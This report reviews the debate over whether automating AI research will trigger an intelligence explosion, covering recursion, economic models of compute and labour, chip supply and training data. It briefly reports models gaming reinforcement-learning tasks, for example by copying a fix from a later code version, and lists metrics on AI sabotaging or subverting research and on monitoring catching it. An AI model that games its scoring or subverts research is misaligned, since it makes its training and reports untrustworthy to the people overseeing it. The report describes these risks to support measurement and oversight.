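### Who directs the research

Writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion by who controls the process. In weak recursion, people use a technology as an important input for making more or better versions of it, as when metalworkers used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, since even parents who pass on knowledge to their children don't design better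 brains for them.

Ball accepts METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion. But METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specified them, following goals set by managers and executives. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in METR's report or in what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. He adds that although METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, companies have hugely increased the compute they use to run models for coding, experiment design and data generation. The money available to buy chips would therefore limit progress that depends on this compute.

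Evidence from OpenAI partly supports him. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, according to OpenAI staff, most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. In pre-training, some said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's Codex agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another pre-training specialist thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

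Ball's distinction doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating, because an autonomous system could run out of good ideas, and a company can speed up a great deal without an autonomous system. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, self-amplification need not start at a particular level of AI capability and can begin before anyone notices faster progress. People who expect an explosion can therefore agree that recursion is still weak but remain worried, especially if they expect AI to acquire research taste soon.

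Ball does not expect slow progress either. Early in 2026 he predicted in Hyperdimensional that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly through AI. In November he wrote that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the following year than ever before, and could make AI considerably more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He opposes both giving AI control over its own development and banning the use of AI to improve AI.

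### Progress that depends on the wider economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines provided far more physical power, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and each change made the others more valuable. Besiroglu expects very clever AI to be only one of many parts of a similar transformation.

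Erdil and Besiroglu argued that AI still lacked several major abilities. Over about ten years, they said, the computation used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI had gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language well, roughly once every three years or three orders of magnitude. They thought only three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would yield about one more major ability. Erdil therefore guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier.

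The estimate depends on what counts as a major ability, and recent progress makes it look slow. One ability they thought might be missing was staying on track during very long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though the agents still failed at most of these tasks.

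Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives more reasons why AI progress depends on the rest of the economy. AI companies need customers to justify the cost of their chips, and customers' use of a model shows where it fails and provides data for improving the next one. AI may find ways around the steps it can't automate, but this also takes time. India's drug industry found much cheaper ways to make medicines in the 1990s, but it needed years of trials and regulatory work before it changed the market.

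Eth and Davidson can reply that a software intelligence explosion requires automating only AI research. A company could use its best models internally long before farms, courts and hospitals had adapted to them. This argument holds if the company already has enough money and chips and can produce the training data it needs, so the disagreement is partly about how long it could operate without selling to outside customers.

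Connections between industries could also speed up the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. They find that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether it does so in reality depends on how strong these connections are, and building factories and changing laws would still take time.

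Erdil and Besiroglu still expect explosive economic growth once AI has acquired the missing abilities and the rest of the economy has changed along with it. Technologik also expects a period of very high growth, but doubts that the wider economy will grow faster than exponentially before the end of the decade.

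## The case that present evidence cannot decide

Some people who know both cases well conclude that nobody can yet choose between them, because the recent evidence fits the early stage of either an explosion or a long, gradual rise.

### Four pictures of the same process

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society met for a day and a half. Participants came from both camps, including Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects slower change.

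Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they imagined the process differently. They describe four possibilities:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement helps it take over more. It might make research 20% more productive at first, then ten times, 100 times and 1,000 times, while people drop out of the process.
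- **Fizzle:** AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding, so capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates coding and experiments, for example, but can't come up with new research programmes or operate data centres. The work left to people limits the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over some tasks, people find that further progress needs something else that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

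At first, these would be hard to tell apart. In all four, AI takes on more research tasks and people get more done.

Participants could also explain away evidence against their view. In mid-2025, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models had little general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer, and predict that the models would quickly catch up once it improved.

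Evidence of fast progress is also ambiguous. If AI automates more research tasks every year, an optimist can expect those tasks to help automate the rest. A sceptic can reply that AI has started with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress only means that it will reach the hard ones sooner. If nobody has run into a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or there may be one that has not begun to matter.

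### Neptune and Vulcan

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it largely to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from it, they also need assumptions about their instruments and the rest of the world. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

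Astronomers faced this problem twice in the 19th century. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. This led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and this time the error was in Newton's theory. The orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced that theory with general relativity.

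Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, compares this with the debate about AI. Someone who calls a bottleneck temporary, or recent progress unrepresentative, is protecting a theory by changing an assumption around it, as Le Verrier did. This can be reasonable, but it is hard to know in advance whether the new assumption will turn out to be right, as with Neptune, or wrong, as with Vulcan.

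Jang goes further than the workshop by claiming that no evidence can settle the matter in advance, whereas Toner and colleagues say only that it will be difficult. Philosophers disagree about how serious underdetermination is in general. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory "little more than speculation". The case about AI depends only on the weaker claim that today's evidence is insufficient, and better evidence could change that.

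The story of the two planets also suggests that a changed assumption deserves more trust if it leads to a new prediction that comes true. Le Verrier's calculation gave astronomers a place to look, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of it on the night he received Le Verrier's letter. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never confirmed a sighting. Someone who blames a model's failures on bad software should therefore say how much better the model will do with good software, and by when. Someone who thinks the automated tasks are unusually easy should name some that AI will still fail at in a year.

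People in this debate sometimes change their minds. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, revised their predicted dates after METR's report on Anthropic. Evidence can therefore weaken particular versions of each view even if it can't yet decide between them.

### The quantities that would decide it

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists break the disagreement down into quantities that somebody could, in principle, measure. In their basic calculation, AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs if three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

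- **The return to research** is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It plays much the same role as the feedback parameter r.
- **The research response** is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- **The capability response** is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

The economists consider the capability response the best measured. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with three times as much compute score about seven ECI points higher, and the economists assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. With these values, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra ECI point increased research effort by more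 than about 15%.

The economists have almost no direct evidence on the research response, so they make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though it relies on a staff figure the economists think is too high. They add that the gain per point is probably rising.

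Other published figures would reverse this result, which seems to favour the gradual view. The economists' figure for algorithmic efficiency, a tripling every year, covers only the main training run. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold only about 7%. The same 9% would then mean that the acceleration is already sustaining itself.

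Other figures raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the economists assumed, each unit of input is producing less than they estimated. They can't correct for this because they have no data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research relative to staff and experiments.

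More recent reports from staff are also inconclusive. Anthropic's staff used to say they were four times as productive and now say 12 times. On the economists' original assumptions, that gain would exceed the threshold if the models had improved by less than about seven ECI points between the two reports. But Anthropic's internal scores aren't comparable with the public ones, and a threefold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by less than threefold, because research effort also depends on chips.

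The economists also want to know how easily extra researchers can make up for less experiment compute. Attempts to measure this have been inconclusive. Ideally, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see what they achieved, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

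Even if someone measured all these quantities, they could change later. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half the original compute. Progress might speed up for a while and look like the start of an explosion, then slow down. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

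*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a further reason not to judge from the speed of progress alone. More money and chips can make progress fast even when the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to amplify itself. Improvements that spread between companies can make progress self-amplifying across the industry even if it isn't within any single company, so studying one company could miss the effect. A better test would follow several generations of models and compare how much each one helps research with how much harder further progress has become.

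### What researchers want companies to measure

The workshop participants wanted more data even though they expected to disagree about it. Some of the indicators they proposed concern general abilities, such as completing long tasks, handling messy tasks with unclear goals, and learning new skills while working. Others test AI's skill at AI research, arranged as a ladder from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting a research strategy. AI can't fully automate research until it reaches the top, but it might get there only shortly before full automation, so Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly it climbs the lower rungs. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy.

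Participants also wanted information from inside AI companies, such as the size of the tasks staff give to AI. This information shows what happens in real work, which tests often don't, but it tends to arrive later, and companies may want to keep it secret.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research, because AI could speed up research beyond people's ability to check it.

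| How to collect the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and both together; how often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Staff surveys | Use of AI and reported gains in productivity; AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run |
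| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and differences in their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Some of these would fill gaps in the economists' calculation. For instance, a breakdown of a company's compute use would show how much goes to running AI researchers. Companies have begun to publish some of this information, but they choose what to release.

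Chan and colleagues say no single metric is enough. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing people, or because chips have become more expensive. The number of researchers could stay the same or grow until shortly before full automation, since people become more valuable while some of the work still requires them.

Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened. Suppose AI does everything except choose the direction of research, and that task limits the pace of the rest. The metrics would show a lot of automation but little acceleration. If AI then learned to choose the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly changed. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues recommend independent checks. For sensitive figures, they suggest industry-wide totals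 or confidential reports to governments.

### Acting without knowing

Jang argues against waiting for clearer evidence because it might arrive only after the time to prepare has passed. Astronomers could spend decades looking for Vulcan without anyone coming to harm. But AI research could accelerate inside a company with few visible signs until its systems began to affect the outside world, so a government that waits is in practice relying on the gradual view being right.

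Uncertainty doesn't make an explosion likely, either. The two economists writing for METR could not rule out a rapid acceleration, but its probability could still be low. In a forecasting study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. These forecasts predate the evidence from 2026, but even an 8% chance of a very large harm would justify inexpensive precautions, though not every precaution regardless of cost.

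The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now. Toner and colleagues recommend some measures that would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, such as better defences against cyberattacks, preparations for job losses, and emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Strict disclosure laws could backfire. Some participants with government experience said that AI companies were willing to share information with officials informally, and such laws might make the companies' lawyers more cautious about this. The laws could also require figures that soon stop being useful. Participants supported more transparency but disagreed about how much of it should be compulsory.

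People can make an emergency plan without first agreeing on a forecast. They can decide in advance what to do if, for example, independent measurements show that a leading company's pace of improvement has doubled again.

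## Whether computing power limits the feedback loop

AI companies could probably run millions of automated researchers on the chips they already have. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models can produce about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. If that many tokens equals a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that AI as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

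These figures cover only the thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that artificial researchers still need to run experiments and collect data. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a day. With 1,000 researchers, each can run one experiment a day, but with a million, each can run one only about every three years.

Experiments already used most research compute before AI agents did much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

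### From Amdahl's law to a production function

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of how much the waiting matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the work now takes, counting the old time as 1. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 0.09 and the other 10% still takes 0.1, for a total of 0.19, so the whole job is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the rest would still take 0.1, so the speed-up could never exceed ten.

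The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, a company with plenty of labour and few chips would work differently. Its researchers might spend a week analysing an idea that they would previously have just tested. Economists allow for this with a standard production function:

Y = (aL^q + (1 − a)K^q)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here L is research labour, K is compute, Y is the pace of software progress, and a is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding chips does not speed up progress. If it is 1 or above, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

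We can find the effect of adding labour alone by setting today's labour, compute and pace to 1, holding compute at 1, and setting a to 0.5. If the elasticity is below 1, q is negative, so L^q shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term then remains, and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/q). At an elasticity of 0.5, q is −1 and the pace can at most double. At 0.8, q is −0.25 and the limit is 16 times today's pace.

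| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The bottom four rows are nearly the same with ten times the labour, so it is hard to estimate the elasticity from what has happened so far. Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra estimated that researchers must find better methods two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Those figures fit an elasticity of 0.7 about as well as one of 0.9, although the maximum is 5 at 0.7 and 512 at 0.9.

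The maximum also depends on a, the weight on compute. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, this weight should equal compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a guess of about two-thirds for that share. With that weight, the maximum would fall from 16 to about 5 at an elasticity of 0.8, and from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5.

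Even without a maximum, a shortage of chips can keep progress from accelerating. With an elasticity of 1 and a compute share of two-thirds, 1% more labour adds only a third of 1% to research effort. According to the same essay, this cuts its estimates of the feedback parameter r to a third, which puts them all below 1. Eth and Davidson only halved theirs when they corrected for the same problem. An r of 2.5, for example, would still be above 1 if halved, but not if divided by three.

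### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses the first estimates used in this debate, which came from manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would soon end an explosion. Davidson reports that estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Under the formula above, these values would limit the pace to somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's.

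In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity using data from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu used price changes to estimate how easily compute can replace labour. Over the years they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. When the relative price of compute halves, for example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 means that compute per employee rises 1.4-fold, while an elasticity of 2 means that it rises fourfold. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

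They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that each experiment cost more relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they had no good substitute for experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

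So the same data suggest either that compute is no obstacle or that it is an almost total one. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption largely determines the second result, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute may use a different definition of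 research, but it shows how uncertain the ratio is.

Other figures also involved guesswork. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and some of the wages came from job advertisements. The method assumes that companies always buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute, which is doubtful in an industry growing this fast.

Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could test the elasticity more cheaply by varying how much AI labour research teams get, rather than how much human labour. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude from limited data that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

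In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes an elasticity of 0.61 from an earlier economic model and tries values from 0 to 0.83. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not a forecast. Knowing the exact elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome. However, the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the compute used for experiments.

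Chips can also limit progress, because a company has to spread the same chips over more work as AI learns to do more kinds of research. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the computing power needed to run AI also falls quickly enough. In 80% of the simulations, reducing it that quickly was harder than making AI able to do more tasks.

### Getting more research out of each chip

Davidson expects the elasticity to be higher in AI research than in factories. Researchers use chips to run experiments, and he thinks better researchers could learn much more from the same chips.

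A team with limited computing power can test an idea on several small models and use the trend to predict how it will work in a large one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones a key question. Some improvements don't show their full value in small tests. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of changes like this may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency.

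Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of possible experiments near that size therefore fell over ten years, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection. But each year companies also had far more compute for smaller experiments, so the history can't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

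Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the number of automated researchers, even if nobody buys more chips. Whitfill and Wu note that this advantage disappears if the models used in experiments have to keep up with the best models. The same method improves the best models too, so an experiment that uses 1% of their training compute needs as much compute as before. Both replies therefore depend on how much researchers can learn from small models.

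Davidson's other main reply is that automated researchers could choose experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how much compute this might save. They gave 20 models eight research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem.

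A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time received a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On these problems, its choice of experiments helped about as much as a chip 2.3 times as fast would have. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Extra thinking may also save some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting, it used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the margin of error includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the results of experiments, since a researcher who already knows the result can skip the experiment. The models' errors have been shrinking, but on the current trend their predictions would not come close to the best possible until about 2030.

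These results support Davidson for small problems with clear scores. Research on the largest models is different because its experiments cost far more and often lack a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 15 months, much more slowly than the multiplier. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less compute, but they are not necessarily getting much further beyond it.

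Davidson also doubts that the production function works for such large changes. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase research labour by many factors of ten. Their estimates also account for extra workers but not for cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

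He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress to speed up by a factor of at least about 30. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and admits that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times as efficient in less than a year. He thinks a shortage of compute would probably matter little at first but could become serious later.

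### The supply of chips in 2026

All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but companies keep adding more. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, provided as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. The world's total at the start of the year was equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

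The total computing power was then doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It can't keep growing faster than sales for long, so unless sales speed up, its growth will slow towards their rate of 2.5-fold a year.

Total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 10% a month. If AI sped up its own development over several years, companies would have many times as many chips by the end. But if this took only a few months, too few new chips would arrive to make much difference, so it would be reasonable to treat the supply as fixed. METR found that faster growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, but we can't infer from this how long extra labour can keep helping.

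Part of the growth in supply was unusually easy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could move production to AI chips without first creating a new industry. Once they have used up that capacity, they will need new factories. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. AI might design a better chip in a few days, but companies would still have to wait for factories to make it and for data centres with enough electricity to run it.

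The AI chips in use at the start of 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. During 2025, OpenAI's computing power rose more than fourfold while its electrical power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Better chips therefore reduce the amount of new power needed, but so far demand for power has still grown quickly.

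AI companies also have to compete for chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI gets compute from several of these companies, and Anthropic has taken over a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI couldn't use effectively.

Within each company, research competes with customers for computing power. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. At least three times, the company accidentally made its coding product worse by trying to free up computing capacity. Moving more chips from customers to research would have worsened these problems and risked the revenue that helps pay for new chips.

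Companies can't always move chips freely between these uses. Writing for OpenAI in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) explains that training, serving customers and running agents around the clock place different demands on chips, networks and power. OpenAI has developed its own chip, Jalapeño, specifically for running models. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily leave more compute for research, since customers find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper.

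Automated researchers need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that a million automated researchers would use about a twentieth of OpenAI's capacity for running models, or half of it if each needed ten times as many tokens. A company short of chips for experiments might therefore do better to run fewer automated researchers and give each more chips to work with.

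## Whether training data limits further progress

AI models need training data as well as chips. People who say that AI is running out of data usually mean human-written text, most of it on the web. Models also learn from recorded demonstrations of someone doing a job step by step, and from practice tasks that the model attempts by itself and a program scores. The supply of human text barely grows. Companies can order more demonstrations and practice tasks, but good ones take time and expertise to make.

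### Human text

In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. In 2024, it predicted that the text would last longer, for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful for training as collections of books and scientific papers, and they are far more plentiful. Models could also train on the same text several times and keep improving.

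*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) started with about 510 trillion tokens on the web pages that search engines cover. It assumed that 10–40% of this text was good enough for training, and that repeated passes could make it worth three to five times as much. Epoch AI put the result at about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. The central estimate for this was 2028, with an 80% chance of it happening between 2026 and 2032.

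According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limited high-quality text was a reason for progress to slow in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. At Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, more than half of training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

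Researchers are also trying to get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that training on a text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much new text, but that the benefit of further passes falls quickly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for better methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), because compute for the main training run was growing fourfold a year and web text only about 3%. They trained small models on 200 million tokens. With ordinary training, too many passes made the models worse at predicting new text, because they began to memorise the training text.

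Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by using much stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large model weights, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need about five times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. Their trends suggest the gain would also hold for larger training sets, but the 200 million tokens behind this estimate are about 50,000 times fewer than leading companies were using in 2024. The method also uses more compute to make up for having less text, so it helps least when chips are scarce.

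### Practice tasks and what they cost

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use practice tasks for AI models. Each task has a setting (known in the industry as a reinforcement learning environment), a goal and a way of scoring the result. For example, a supplier might build a copy of a spreadsheet program, ask the model to summarise revenue by region, and have another program compare the answer with the correct table.

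The training compares good attempts at a task with bad ones, so the model learns nothing if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, companies need a steady supply of harder tasks.

Because the model produces its own attempts, it can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated. But the training rewards whatever scores well, so the scoring has to be reliable. Even in programming, where attempts are easy to check, a program can pass every test and still be badly designed. Models also find ways to cheat, such as looking up the correct repair in a later version of the code. Interviewees said preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

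Most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that companies should pay for high-quality tasks because training is so expensive. If a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. However, their company sells such tasks, and they based the calculation on what customers pay for tokens, which may be much more than the tokens cost to produce.

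Messy work is harder to score. In medicine, doctors write realistic cases and grade the model's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria agreed with other specialists. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who does this for Mercor, a company that organises tens of thousands of experts and pays some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that even making attractive slides can require consultants and designers to write the rubric. Another AI can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts, so an expert doesn't have to grade each one.

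Training environments still cost little compared with chips. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about quality control. Suppliers can find experts, but they struggle to manage large numbers of them and to make sure the experts aren't just getting an AI to write the tasks.

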